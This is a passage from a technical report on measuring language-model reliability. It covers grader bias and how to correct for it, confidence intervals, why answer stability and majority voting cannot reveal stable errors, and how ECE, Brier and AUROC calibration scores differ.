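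The stable answers in this experiment were all initially correct. The results show that such answers can be fragile, but they don't show how common stable errors are or whether those errors change as easily. Peers that unanimously give a false answer are also a harsher test than most real prompts, and accuracy recovered markedly when one peer gave the right answer. Still, a product that adds search results or other agents' messages to its prompts needs a stability test that includes them.

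### Grading by exact match, people and models

The simplest grader checks whether an answer matches the reference exactly. This works well for option letters and numbers, provided the software can read the answer. Althoubi found that one model appeared to give 20 different answers to four-option questions, but excluding the unreadable responses left only four.

Exact match is much worse for free text. In a pilot by Feng and colleagues, it rejected 48 of 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. A grader with those error rates would mark about 284 of the correct answers among our 800 accepted answers as wrong, in addition to the 120 real errors, and selective risk would appear to be about 50% instead of 15%. In the same pilot, a grader that accepted any answer containing the reference rejected only 19 correct answers, but it also accepted 2 wrong ones.

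In their main test, Feng and colleagues had people check the facts in 400 answers to general-knowledge questions, of which 384 turned out to be clearly correct or incorrect. They compared several graders on those 384. Some graders give partial credit, so the table shows averages:

| Grader | Credit given to wrong answers | Credit withheld from correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.0% | 82.1% |
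| Answer contains the reference | 5.8% | 28.4% |
| BEM, a model trained to match answers | 39.5% | 15.3% |
| Language model shown the reference, yes or no | 2.7% | 19.8% |
| FactForm, the researchers' own method | 7.3% | 8.2% |

The language model shown only the reference graded too strictly, mainly because the references were incomplete. The researchers estimate that about 30% of the answers the data set marked incorrect were factually correct. FactForm also gives the grading model a note with evidence from Wikipedia. It builds the note from the question alone, so the answer cannot influence which evidence it finds. Where the references were complete, the simpler language-model grader did better.

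Human graders are the usual standard, but they disagree too. Two annotators independently labeled each of the 400 answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A third person settled the 44 disagreements. To save labor, the team labeled all 167 answers on which FactForm disagreed with another model grader, but only 233 of the other 831, chosen at random. They then gave those 233 more weight so that they represented all 831. A tester can sample and weight accepted answers in the same way, as long as the final calculation uses the weights.

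Even a model grader that usually agrees with people can distort an error rate. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, a model grader and human raters agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. Most of the disagreements were correct answers that the grader rejected. The human raters marked 28.0% of the answers wrong, while the grader marked 37.9% wrong.

Dropping answers that a grader marks "cannot judge" would also introduce bias. In Feng and colleagues' earlier tests, 79% to 89% of these answers were correct, so the error rate would look too high without them.

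### Correcting for the grader's errors

If a tester knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake, simple algebra can remove the bias. Let $x$ be the true share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose the grader catches a share $s$ of the wrong answers and passes a share $t$ of the correct ones. The error rate it reports is then, on average,

$$r=s\,x+(1-t)(1-x).$$

Take a true error rate of 5% and a grader that catches 90% of errors and passes 95% of correct answers. Out of 1,000 accepted answers, the grader marks 45 of the 50 wrong ones as wrong, along with about 47.5 of the 950 correct ones. It reports an error rate of 9.25%, and more than half of the answers behind that figure are correct. Solving for $x$ gives

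$$x=\frac{r-(1-t)}{s+t-1}=\frac{0.0925-0.05}{0.85}=0.05.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It also shows that the direction of the bias depends on the true error rate. The grader in our example overstates the error rate when fewer than a third of the answers are wrong and understates it when more than a third are. Good acceptance rules should have low error rates, so an uncorrected grader will often make them look worse than they are.

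The tester has to estimate $s$ and $t$ from answers that people have also labeled, which adds uncertainty. Suppose the grader marks 800 accepted answers. If $s$ and $t$ were known exactly, the corrected 5% would have a margin of about 2.4 points either way. If they are estimated from 100 wrong and 100 correct labeled answers, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a margin of about 5.3 points, which is larger than the estimate. Nearly all of the extra uncertainty comes from $t$, because most of the accepted answers are correct. Labeling 180 correct answers and 20 wrong ones instead would reduce the margin to about 4.3 points. Lee and colleagues propose labeling a small pilot set first, then using it to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

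*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. GPT-5.4 classified 65,704 pairs of points as similar or not. On 164 pairs with known labels, it recognized 87.1% of the similar pairs and 96.8% of the others. The study's intervals account for both the choice of papers and the uncertainty in those two percentages.

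The calculation assumes that the grader is as accurate on the answers under test as on the labeled answers. Stable errors may break this assumption. Suppose a grader catches 90% of errors in a mixed set but only 40% of the errors that pass the stability test, because it makes some of the same mistakes as the tested model. If the true error rate is 5%, the grader reports 6.75%, and the correction lowers this to 2.1%. If the grader catches only 5% of the stable errors, the same rate at which it marks correct answers wrong, it reports 5% and the corrected estimate is exactly zero.

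A language model used as a grader may share the errors of the model it grades. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models tend to make the same errors, especially if the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, warns that a GPT-based grader may give high scores to clinical text containing errors that GPT models systematically fail to recognize. Adding a second grader may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of grading model and found that the language models repeated nearly all of that model's confident errors. Averaging several runs of the same grader removes only random variation.

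*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction can fail badly when a grader does better on one group of answers than another. The study measures the grader's quality as $J=s+t-1$, where 0 is no better than chance. On biology questions, one grader had a $J$ of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. Using the same correction for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. A small $J$ is harmful even with a single group, because the correction divides by $J$, which magnifies any error in the estimates.

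Fiedler compares models, but the same check makes sense for accepted and rejected answers. The tester should have people label a random sample of accepted answers and calculate $s$ and $t$ from those labels. Estimating $s$ requires enough accepted errors, and finding them can take many labels when the rule is good. Giving the grader a reference answer should also help, since it can then compare two texts instead of relying on its training. In Feng and colleagues' development data, a yes-or-no grader with references wrongly passed only 5 of 624 answers but wrongly failed 66.

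### Graders that prefer short answers

A biased grader can also make one uncertainty score look better than another. ROUGE-L, a common automatic grader, measures how many words an answer and the reference share in the same order. If the reference is "Canberra" and the answer is "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the answer contains the whole reference, but only one of its six words matches. The usual version of ROUGE-L combines these two proportions into a score of 0.29. Many studies set the pass mark at 0.5, so this correct answer would fail.

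Some uncertainty scores also depend on length. One multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, and since each is below 1, longer answers look more uncertain. If a grader passed 50 short correct answers and failed 50 long correct ones, an uncertainty score that measured only length would appear to detect errors perfectly.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, found this problem in real evaluations. They tested eight uncertainty scores with seven graders on four models and four data sets. They measured each score by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The ranking of the scores changed with the grader. Answer length, used as an uncertainty score, was competitive under graders that count matching words but came last under language-model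 graders.

They also had four people label each of 450 answers, and the language-model graders agreed with these labels best. They prove that if a grader's mistakes are unrelated to the uncertainty score, the mistakes add noise but don't systematically favor any score. Mistakes that track the score do favor it, and answer length is only one possible cause. Santilli and colleagues warn that using the same model to grade answers and to score uncertainty could also link the mistakes to the score. Althoubi used exact match on numbers and option letters partly because answer length doesn't affect it.

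Grading errors can also lead a team to choose a worse acceptance rule. Feng and colleagues used exact-match grades to choose among several ways of turning a model's stated confidence into a probability. At a threshold of 0.8, using the chosen methods instead of the model's raw confidence meant accepting 57.4 fewer correct answers per 100 and rejecting only 7.8 more wrong ones. Exact match had marked so many correct answers wrong that rejecting more answers looked worthwhile. The difference was smaller on a fresh set of questions and could have been due to chance.

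### How precise the rate is

Even with perfect grading, a rate from a sample is only an estimate. For 120 errors in 800 accepted answers, the standard 95% interval is

$$0.15\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.15\times 0.85}{800}}\approx 0.15\pm 0.025,$$

or about 12.5% to 17.5%. The false acceptance rate in the same example is 60%, but its denominator is the 200 wrong answers, so its margin is about 6.8 points. Each rate needs an interval based on its own denominator.

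The sample size for selective risk is the number of accepted answers, so stricter rules need more questions to test. At a 15% error rate, a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points requires nearly 800 accepted answers. A rule with 80% coverage accepts that many from about 1,000 questions, while a rule with 20% coverage needs about 4,000.

The standard interval is unreliable for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests in which the true accuracy was known. With 100 questions, the standard 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, which common statistics software can calculate. For 120 errors in 800 answers, the choice hardly matters, because the Wilson interval of 12.7% to 17.6% is close to the standard one.

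It matters a great deal when a tester finds no errors, because the standard interval then shrinks to zero width. If the true error rate is $u$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent answers is $(1-u)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of

$$u=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The calculation for 15 matching samples also applies to questions. If 100 accepted answers contain no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 accepted answers with no errors. These figures assume that the tester fixed the threshold beforehand, since choosing it from the same data requires a stricter bound.

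The formulas also assume independent observations. Twenty samples on each of 1,000 questions give 20,000 graded answers, but they don't carry as much information as answers to 20,000 questions. If answers to the same question have a correlation of $\rho$ in whether they are correct, and there are $k$ samples per question, the true standard error is larger than the naive one by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

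With 20 samples and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is about 3.2. Stable answers are the worst case, because when all 20 samples on a question give the same answer, 19 of them add nothing to the estimate. Published work often gets this wrong. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such comparisons, cites evidence that correct standard errors can be more than three times the naive ones.

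*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the noise from sampling a model's answers from the noise from the choice of questions. Taking more samples per question reduces only the first, so it can't make up for having few questions. The *bootstrap*, the usual way to estimate the uncertainty, should therefore resample questions. The tester draws 1,000 questions at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and keeps all of each question's samples. They recalculate selective risk, repeat the whole process a few thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Althoubi resampled problems in this way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) did the same with questions, keeping each question's paraphrases together. If several questions concern one passage of text, the tester should resample passages.

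Bowyer and colleagues found bootstrap intervals too narrow for small samples. Also, if the data contain no errors, every resample will contain none either. The $3/n$ bound, where $n$ is the number of questions, is safer in that case.

A tester also has to decide whether to count each question once or count every result. In Ding's data, up to nine people sampled the same question with the same model, giving 5,300 results from 394 questions. Ding reports some rates per result and others per question. A question with nine results counts nine times in a per-result rate, so if the questions that more people sampled were unusually hard, that rate would be higher than the per-question rate.

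### Reporting checklist

A report of selective risk should state:

- the model version, test date, prompt, temperature and any added context;
- the acceptance rule and threshold, and whether the tester fixed them before seeing the results;
- where the questions came from and how many there were;
- the number of samples per question, and how the tester decided that two answers meant the same;
- all four counts, with abstentions, unreadable outputs and ungraded answers listed separately;
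- coverage, and the error rate with no rule, next to selective risk;
- who or what graded the answers, what it could see, and how often it was wrong on accepted answers;
- an interval for each rate, and whether it comes from resampling questions.

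## Why stability cannot tell a stable error from a correct answer

All the error rates so far depend on labels, which take time and money to collect. A strict enough stability test would be cheaper if it let through only correct answers. A short argument shows why nobody can rely on one to do this:

1. A stability score depends only on the model's outputs, and in particular on how often its answers match.
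2. Two questions can produce the same distribution of outputs, even though the most common answer is true for one question and false for the other.
3. The score therefore behaves in the same way for both questions, and no threshold on it separates them.

Suppose an imaginary model answers two questions about capital cities 20 times each:

| | Capital of Canada | Capital of Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | Ottawa, 95% | Istanbul, 95% |
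| Other answer | Toronto, 5% | Ankara, 5% |
| Correct answer | Ottawa | Ankara |
| Entropy of the answers | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Chance of at least 80% agreement | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Chance that all 20 samples match | 36% | 36% |

The last three rows depend only on the 95% and the 5%, so they have to be the same for both questions. Raising the cutoff from 80% agreement to 100% makes the rule much less likely to accept "Istanbul", but it does exactly the same to "Ottawa". If $S$ is any stability score, then for every threshold $t$

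$$\Pr(S\ge t\mid \text{Canada})=\Pr(S\ge t\mid \text{Turkey}).$$

A rule that used an atlas to reject "Istanbul" would separate the two questions, but only because of the information in the atlas. The argument also applies to rules that monitor a single reasoning chain, because one chain can settle on a false answer as early and as firmly as another settles on a true one.

A single question is enough to support the second premise if its correct answer changes. Suppose a model with no search tool correctly names a town's mayor 95% of the time, and then the mayor loses an election. The model's weights haven't changed, so it gives the same name as often as before, and every stability score stays the same even though the answer is now false.

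### What more sampling does

More samples make a stability score more precise. The standard error of agreement on either capital is about 5 percentage points with 20 samples and about 0.5 with 2,000. But the scores for both questions converge on 95%, so the extra precision doesn't help tell the questions apart.

Repetition removes *sampling noise*, the chance that a draw differs from the model's most likely answer. A single sample about Canada is wrong 5% of the time, while a vote over 20 samples is almost never wrong. A *systematic error* occurs when the most likely answer is false, and voting confirms it. For Turkey, voting discards the 5% of samples that are correct. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) points out that a correct answer that appears only once can never win the vote.

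The wrong answer doesn't need anything like 95% of the probability to win. Suppose the model gives the true answer 35% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, with the other 20% scattered over answers that hardly ever repeat. With ties broken at random, the vote goes as follows:

| Samples | True answer wins | Leading wrong answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 45% |
| 10 | 36% | 64% |
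| 40 | 24% | 76% |
| 100 | 13% | 87% |
| 400 | 1% | 99% |

Voting over ten samples is very slightly more accurate than using one, because scattered answers no longer win the vote. Beyond ten, adding samples mostly makes the wrong answer more likely to win. A tester who tried only ten samples could conclude that voting was harmless on this question. An 80% cutoff on agreement would reject nearly all the larger votes, since agreement settles near 45%, but a system that returns the most common answer regardless of agreement would not reject them.

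*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that a majority vote converges on the model's most likely answer, after adding up the probabilities of all the reasoning chains that lead to it. Whether that answer is correct plays no part in the proof. It follows, as *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) shows, that if a wrong answer is more likely than the correct one, the chance of the vote returning the correct one tends to zero. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) gives a bound on how fast this happens. If the two answers have probabilities $p_w$ and $p_c$, with $p_w$ the larger, the chance that the correct one wins a vote of $N$ samples is at most

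$$e^{-N(\sqrt{p_w}-\sqrt{p_c})^2}.$$

For 45% and 35%, this is about 0.2% at 1,000 samples.

Real models do favor wrong answers on some questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compared single samples with votes over 64 samples on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains were on fewer questions but larger. Qwen's largest gain on a single question was 66 percentage points, and its largest loss was 47. Both models are small and barely beat guessing on these four-option questions, so stronger models would probably favor a wrong option less often.

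### Condorcet's condition

The mathematical case for voting goes back to a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that jurors answer a yes-or-no question, that each has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that their errors are independent. Under these conditions, the chance of a correct majority rises with the size of the jury and approaches 1, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. If each juror is right 60% of the time, a jury of 11 is right 75% of the time and a jury of 101 is right 98% of the time. If each juror is right only 40% of the time, those figures fall to 25% and 2%.

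List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic democracy*, extended the theorem to votes among more than two options. The correct answer then doesn't need a majority. It only has to be more likely than each wrong answer:

$$P(a^*\mid q)>P(a\mid q)\quad\text{for every wrong answer } a,$$

where $a^*$ is the correct answer to question $q$. In the example above, 35% would have been enough if the 45% had been split between two wrong answers with 25% and 20%. Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that wrong answers scatter more than correct ones matters for this reason.

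Repeated samples satisfy the independence condition for any one question, since the program draws each one without using the others. They don't satisfy it over a whole set of questions, because every sample on a question comes from the same weights and the same prompt. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, describe the same problem in a courtroom. An observer who knows that the defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors voted to acquit will suspect that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit too. If the jurors' errors were independent, the first ten votes would not help predict the eleventh.

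In Dietrich and List's model, voting removes the jurors' mistakes in reading the evidence but can't correct misleading evidence. They prove that, as the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually below 1. Even a unanimous jury of unlimited size may not establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

The same limit applies to a model. Suppose it answers yes-or-no questions, and each sample has a 60% chance of being right on 80% of the questions and a 40% chance on the rest, for an average of 56%. Someone who applied Condorcet's theorem to that average would expect a majority vote of 1,001 samples to be right almost every time. The actual accuracy is 80%, the share of questions where the likelier answer is correct, and more samples won't raise it.

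Applying the theorem to one question at a time doesn't solve the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension between the theorem's two conditions. Independence is plausible only after fixing everything the voters share, but once that is fixed, there will almost always be some misleading cases in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, which violates the other condition.

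### Why unlabeled outputs can't reveal the error rate

Stability can't identify individual errors, and a large log of outputs without correctness labels can't show how common they are. Suppose the log contains 800 stable answers that the rule accepted. It is consistent with a selective risk of 5%, with 40 false answers, and with one of 50%, with 400. The two cases differ only in which answers are true, and the log doesn't record that. This also applies to arithmetic questions. Their correct answers couldn't have been different, but a tester without labels still doesn't know how many of the logged answers are false.

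Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, prove a general version of this for AI agents that share a representation. The truth affects these agents' outputs only through a common intermediate step, and changing how that step relates to the truth does not change the distribution of outputs. If the shared step fully determines the group's decision, the group's accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%, and adding agents doesn't narrow the range. In their example, three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers, and human experts would accept 120 of the 200. Without the experts' verdicts, the nominations are as consistent with an acceptance rate of 0% or 100% as with the actual 60%.

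Labels from a different set of questions don't solve the problem either. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) considers labeled data from one source, such as a benchmark, and unlabeled data from another, such as a log of users' questions. It proves that accuracy on the unlabeled data can be determined only if further assumptions settle how inputs there relate to correct labels.

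Garg and colleagues also offer a practical method. It picks a confidence threshold so that the share of labeled examples above it equals the model's accuracy on those examples, then predicts accuracy on new data as the share above the same threshold. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods across a range of image and language data. But if users ask questions where the model is confidently wrong more often than on the benchmark, the method can't detect the difference. Garg and colleagues say the method must fail on some kinds of change in the data.

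Other methods estimate accuracy from agreement between classifiers, with no labels at all. Suppose two yes-or-no classifiers are equally accurate and make independent errors. If each is right with probability $p$, they agree with probability

$$p^2+(1-p)^2.$$

If two classifiers with the same accuracy, $p$, make independent errors on yes/no questions and agree on 82% of them, $p$ is either 90% or 10%. If they also beat chance, it is 90%. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) proves that a method of this kind converges on the true accuracies under standard independence assumptions. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) adds logical constraints, such as that two categories can't both apply, and gets within a few percent of the true accuracy on four real data sets.

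These results show that the assumptions are sometimes good enough, but they fit stable errors poorly because those errors are not independent. The formula would give an estimated accuracy of 100% for two models that always agree, no matter how many of their answers were false. Adding more samples from one model has the same problem.

Unlabeled outputs can at least prove that some errors exist. A model that accepts both "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72" must be wrong about one of them. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses such pairs to study errors that two models share. In its illustration, both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they both also accept the true claim. These 6 contradictions prove a shared error rate of at least 6%. In the other 4 pairs the models are consistent, and the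 same outputs would be correct if the other claim were the true one.

Contradictions therefore give a lower bound on the error rate but no useful upper bound. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no further unlabeled statistic can raise the lower bound without assumptions about which claims are true. The bound is least informative for the models that look most reliable, because a model that never contradicts itself has a lower bound of zero however often it is wrong.

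The labels need to include errors as well as correct answers. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves, in an idealized setting, that a detector trained only on correct statements generally can't learn to recognize false ones. Adding false statements labeled as false makes detection possible.

### Objections

Ding found a weak positive correlation between agreement and correctness in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark. This is a good reason to use agreement, but it doesn't show which individual stable answers are wrong. Suppose 900 of 1,000 unanimous answers are correct. Someone who knows only that an answer was unanimous should be 90% confident in it. But all 1,000 answers have the same agreement score, so no stricter cutoff will remove the 100 errors. Calculating the 90% also requires labeled answers, and the figure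 could be very different for another model or harder questions.

A false answer can pass a stability test even if it is slightly less stable than a true one. If a model gives a true answer 95% of the time and a false one 90% of the time, a rule that requires 18 matches out of 20 accepts the true answer in 92% of tests and the false one in 68%. True and false answers that are equally stable might be rare for some models and questions. Perhaps text about true facts is so uniform that models repeat them more reliably than they repeat mistakes, and nearly every answer above 95% agreement is correct. Measuring how much true and false answers overlap in stability requires labels. In Tan and colleagues' tests, semantic entropy was about as good as a coin toss, or worse, at separating stable errors from correct answers.

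A system can use more than stability to tell a stable error from a correct answer. The model's internal activations may differ between the Canada and Turkey questions even when the answer counts match. Another model may correctly answer that the capital of Turkey is Ankara, and an encyclopedia gives that answer. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made stable errors. The argument doesn't rule out any of these methods, because it applies to stability alone.

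Some of this additional evidence has a similar limitation, though. When the mayor loses the election, nothing inside the model changes, so its activations are no more useful than its answers for detecting the error. A second model trained before the election will probably give the old name too. A news report from after the election would show that the name is out of date.

### Why models repeat the same wrong answer

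The argument applies regardless of why a model favors a wrong answer. The cause still matters to a tester because it determines which changes to the test could expose the error.

Ding tested the effect of option position by drawing 50 answers to each of 48 multiple-choice science questions from GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, first with the options in their original order and then in two random orders. If a model chose by content, shuffling would make no difference. After shuffling, the smaller model's majority vote fell from 50% correct to 29%, and the larger one's from 46% to 39%. The smaller model's majority vote picked the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions, compared with 56% for the larger one. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, instead of the expected 25%, whatever text was there. With only 48 questions, the intervals are wide. Option position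 can't explain stable errors in free-text answers, but in multiple-choice tests a tester can check for this cause by shuffling the options.

The other tested cause is reasoning. Althoubi compared the same weights with reasoning on and off, and wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on. This comparison rules out model size, training data and a fixed position preference as explanations for the difference. The result also held when Althoubi used only questions that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. Reasoning explains why wrong answers cluster more tightly, but not why they cluster on one particular answer. The comparison also doesn't show that reasoning produces more stable errors overall. Althoubi withdrew a count of unanimously wrong questions because the two modes differ in accuracy, which made the count an unfair comparison.

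The idea that models repeat misconceptions from their training text is plausible but unproven. Tan and colleagues suggest both this and biases from later supervised training as explanations, and call for controlled experiments. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and interpreted this as a sign of shared misconceptions. Badly written options or a mistake in the answer key could produce the same pattern. A proper test would train otherwise identical models with and without the misconception in their data.

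The evidence for shortcuts is a little better. Jo's car-wash experiment shows that the prompt affects the error, but it doesn't establish that a distance-based shortcut caused the error. Most of the failed answers were about distance, but the reasons a model writes down may not be what produced its answer.

Ding also suggests that *post-training*, the further training that makes a model follow instructions and suit human preferences, may concentrate probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be true. This would fit the finding that GPT-4.1's answers were more consistent than the smaller model's but no more accurate. However, that finding comes from comparing two finished models, and Ding says the study does not identify the cause. Comparing the same model before and after post-training would be more informative.

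Some apparent stable errors may not be errors. Ding reports that a minority of the science questions seem ambiguous or mislabeled, including one that models consistently answered against the official key. Bahuguna rejects the general explanation that models are overconfident as merely a label, because it doesn't predict when agreement will indicate correctness on another benchmark or explain why Llama-3-8B was less accurate on the questions where its samples agreed most than on those where they agreed least.

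## What calibration and uncertainty scores show and hide

Researchers need a measure of a model's confidence before they can call the model overconfident. They read the probabilities it assigns to its own words, ask it how sure it is, or repeat a question and compare the meanings of its answers.

### How four common scores work

Token probability comes straight from the way a model writes. The probability of an answer $y$ with $n$ tokens, given the question $x$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

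$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, their product is 0.68. To correct for length, researchers often use the geometric mean, here 0.88, or the average log-probability, which ranks answers in the same order. The score depends on wording, so a model that divides its probability between "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" looks unsure even though the two answers mean the same thing.

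To compute P(True), Tan and colleagues prompted the model with the question, its own answer, and the options "A. True" and "B. False". The score is the probability the model gives to "A".

Stated confidence is the number a model writes when asked how sure it is. Evaluators can collect it from any model, including commercial ones that don't reveal token probabilities. But the number is generated text, and may partly reflect how the model follows instructions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that a model can have accurate token probabilities and inaccurate stated confidence, or the reverse. A good result for one is therefore weak evidence about the other.

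Semantic entropy needs repeated samples. As *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the calculation, an entailment model groups the answers that mean the same, and $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. The score is

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k.$$

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, with seven answers of Canberra, two of Sydney and one of Melbourne. Then

$$H=-(0.7\ln 0.7+0.2\ln 0.2+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.25+0.32+0.23=0.80.$$

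Ten matching answers give an entropy of 0, whether they are right or wrong, and ten different answers give $\ln 10\approx 2.30$. Some versions weight each group by the token probabilities of its answers instead of counting the answers.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and in a 2024 *Nature* paper with Kossen they applied it to detecting hallucinations. The method fixed a weakness of token probability by no longer counting different wordings of one answer as disagreement. They acknowledged in the *Nature* paper that it has trouble with errors a model repeats. According to Tan and colleagues, though, the early work did not measure how common such errors were or how much they hurt detection.

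*Semantic Energy* (2025) states that entropy would reflect real uncertainty only if the model had seen every possible response in training and learned their frequencies without bias.

The scores can also be misleading when the model has made no error. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) points out that having several good answers to a question lowers token probability as well as agreement, since four equally likely answers get only 0.25 each. Underspecified questions can have the opposite effect, because a generic reply that fits several readings can get a high probability, and the scores then don't show that the question was unclear. For some models, stated confidence was a better indicator of unclear questions.

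### What each measure of a score misses

A score is *calibrated* if, among the answers that get a confidence of $p$, a share $p$ are correct. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how far a score is from this. The tester sorts the $N$ answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

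$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\bigr|.$$

The *Brier score*, which dates from 1950, skips the bins. It is the average squared difference between each answer's confidence $c_i$ and its correctness $z_i$, which is 1 or 0:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac1N\sum_i(c_i-z_i)^2.$$

Lower is better for both. AUROC ignores the numbers and looks only at their order. Written out, with ties counting as half, it is

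$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr(c_{\text{correct}}>c_{\text{wrong}})+\tfrac12\Pr(c_{\text{correct}}=c_{\text{wrong}}).$$

The risk–coverage curve shows the selective risk at every cutoff a system might choose.

The four measures can disagree completely. Here are three made-up scores for the same 1,000 answers, of which 800 are correct:

| Score | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Selective risk at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
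| Constant: 0.80 for every answer | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 | 20% |
| Two-level: 0.95 for 800 answers (40 wrong), 0.20 for 200 answers (160 wrong) | 0 | 0.070 | 0.875 | 5% |
| Narrow: 0.95 for every correct answer, 0.94 for every wrong one | 0.148 | 0.179 | 1.00 | 0% |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated, since 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.80 are correct, but it is useless for deciding which answers to accept.

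The two-level score is also perfectly calibrated, and much more useful. But a system that accepts the answers scored at 95% returns 40 wrong answers with the same confidence as the 760 correct ones. Calibration can't rule this out. If the 95% group had no errors, it would be miscalibrated, because its answers should have been scored at 100%.

The narrow score separates correct answers from wrong ones perfectly, but it has a worse ECE and Brier score than the constant score. A tester could use some labeled answers to find the right cutoff and recalibrate the score. The narrow score's ECE also depends on the bins. It is 0.148 with a single bin from 0.9 to 1 and 0.228 with separate bins for 0.94 and 0.95.

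AUROC has the opposite weakness to ECE. Adding 0.04 to all the two-level scores would leave it unchanged, even though the "99%" group would then have 5% errors and mislead anyone who took the number literally. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration in deployment for this reason. They are right about a user who must act on a stated confidence. A system that sets its cutoff using labeled answers depends more on the order of the scores, which recalibration usually doesn't change. Of the four measures, the risk–coverage curve is closest to what such a system needs, although it only describes questions like the ones in the test.

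Results from real models show why one number isn't enough. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 commercial models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each, and scored their stated confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence each time.

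However, Brier scores depend on both accuracy and the quality of the confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% of the questions right, and a constant confidence of 82.7% would have given it a Brier score of 0.143. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got only 70.5% right but had a Brier score of 0.105, almost the same as the best models' scores. A constant confidence of 70.5% would have given the volunteer 0.208. The volunteer's confidence therefore improved the score far more than Gemini's did, although this is only one person.

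Training a model to be calibrated can produce something like the constant score. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question from three small models. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as correct ones. The researchers then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with a reward that included the Brier score. ECE fell, but AUROC did not rise. The model had mostly shifted between a few common confidence values until they matched its average accuracy. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. ECE and AUROC both improved when the researchers fine-tuned the model on examples covering the whole range of confidence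 before training it with the reward.

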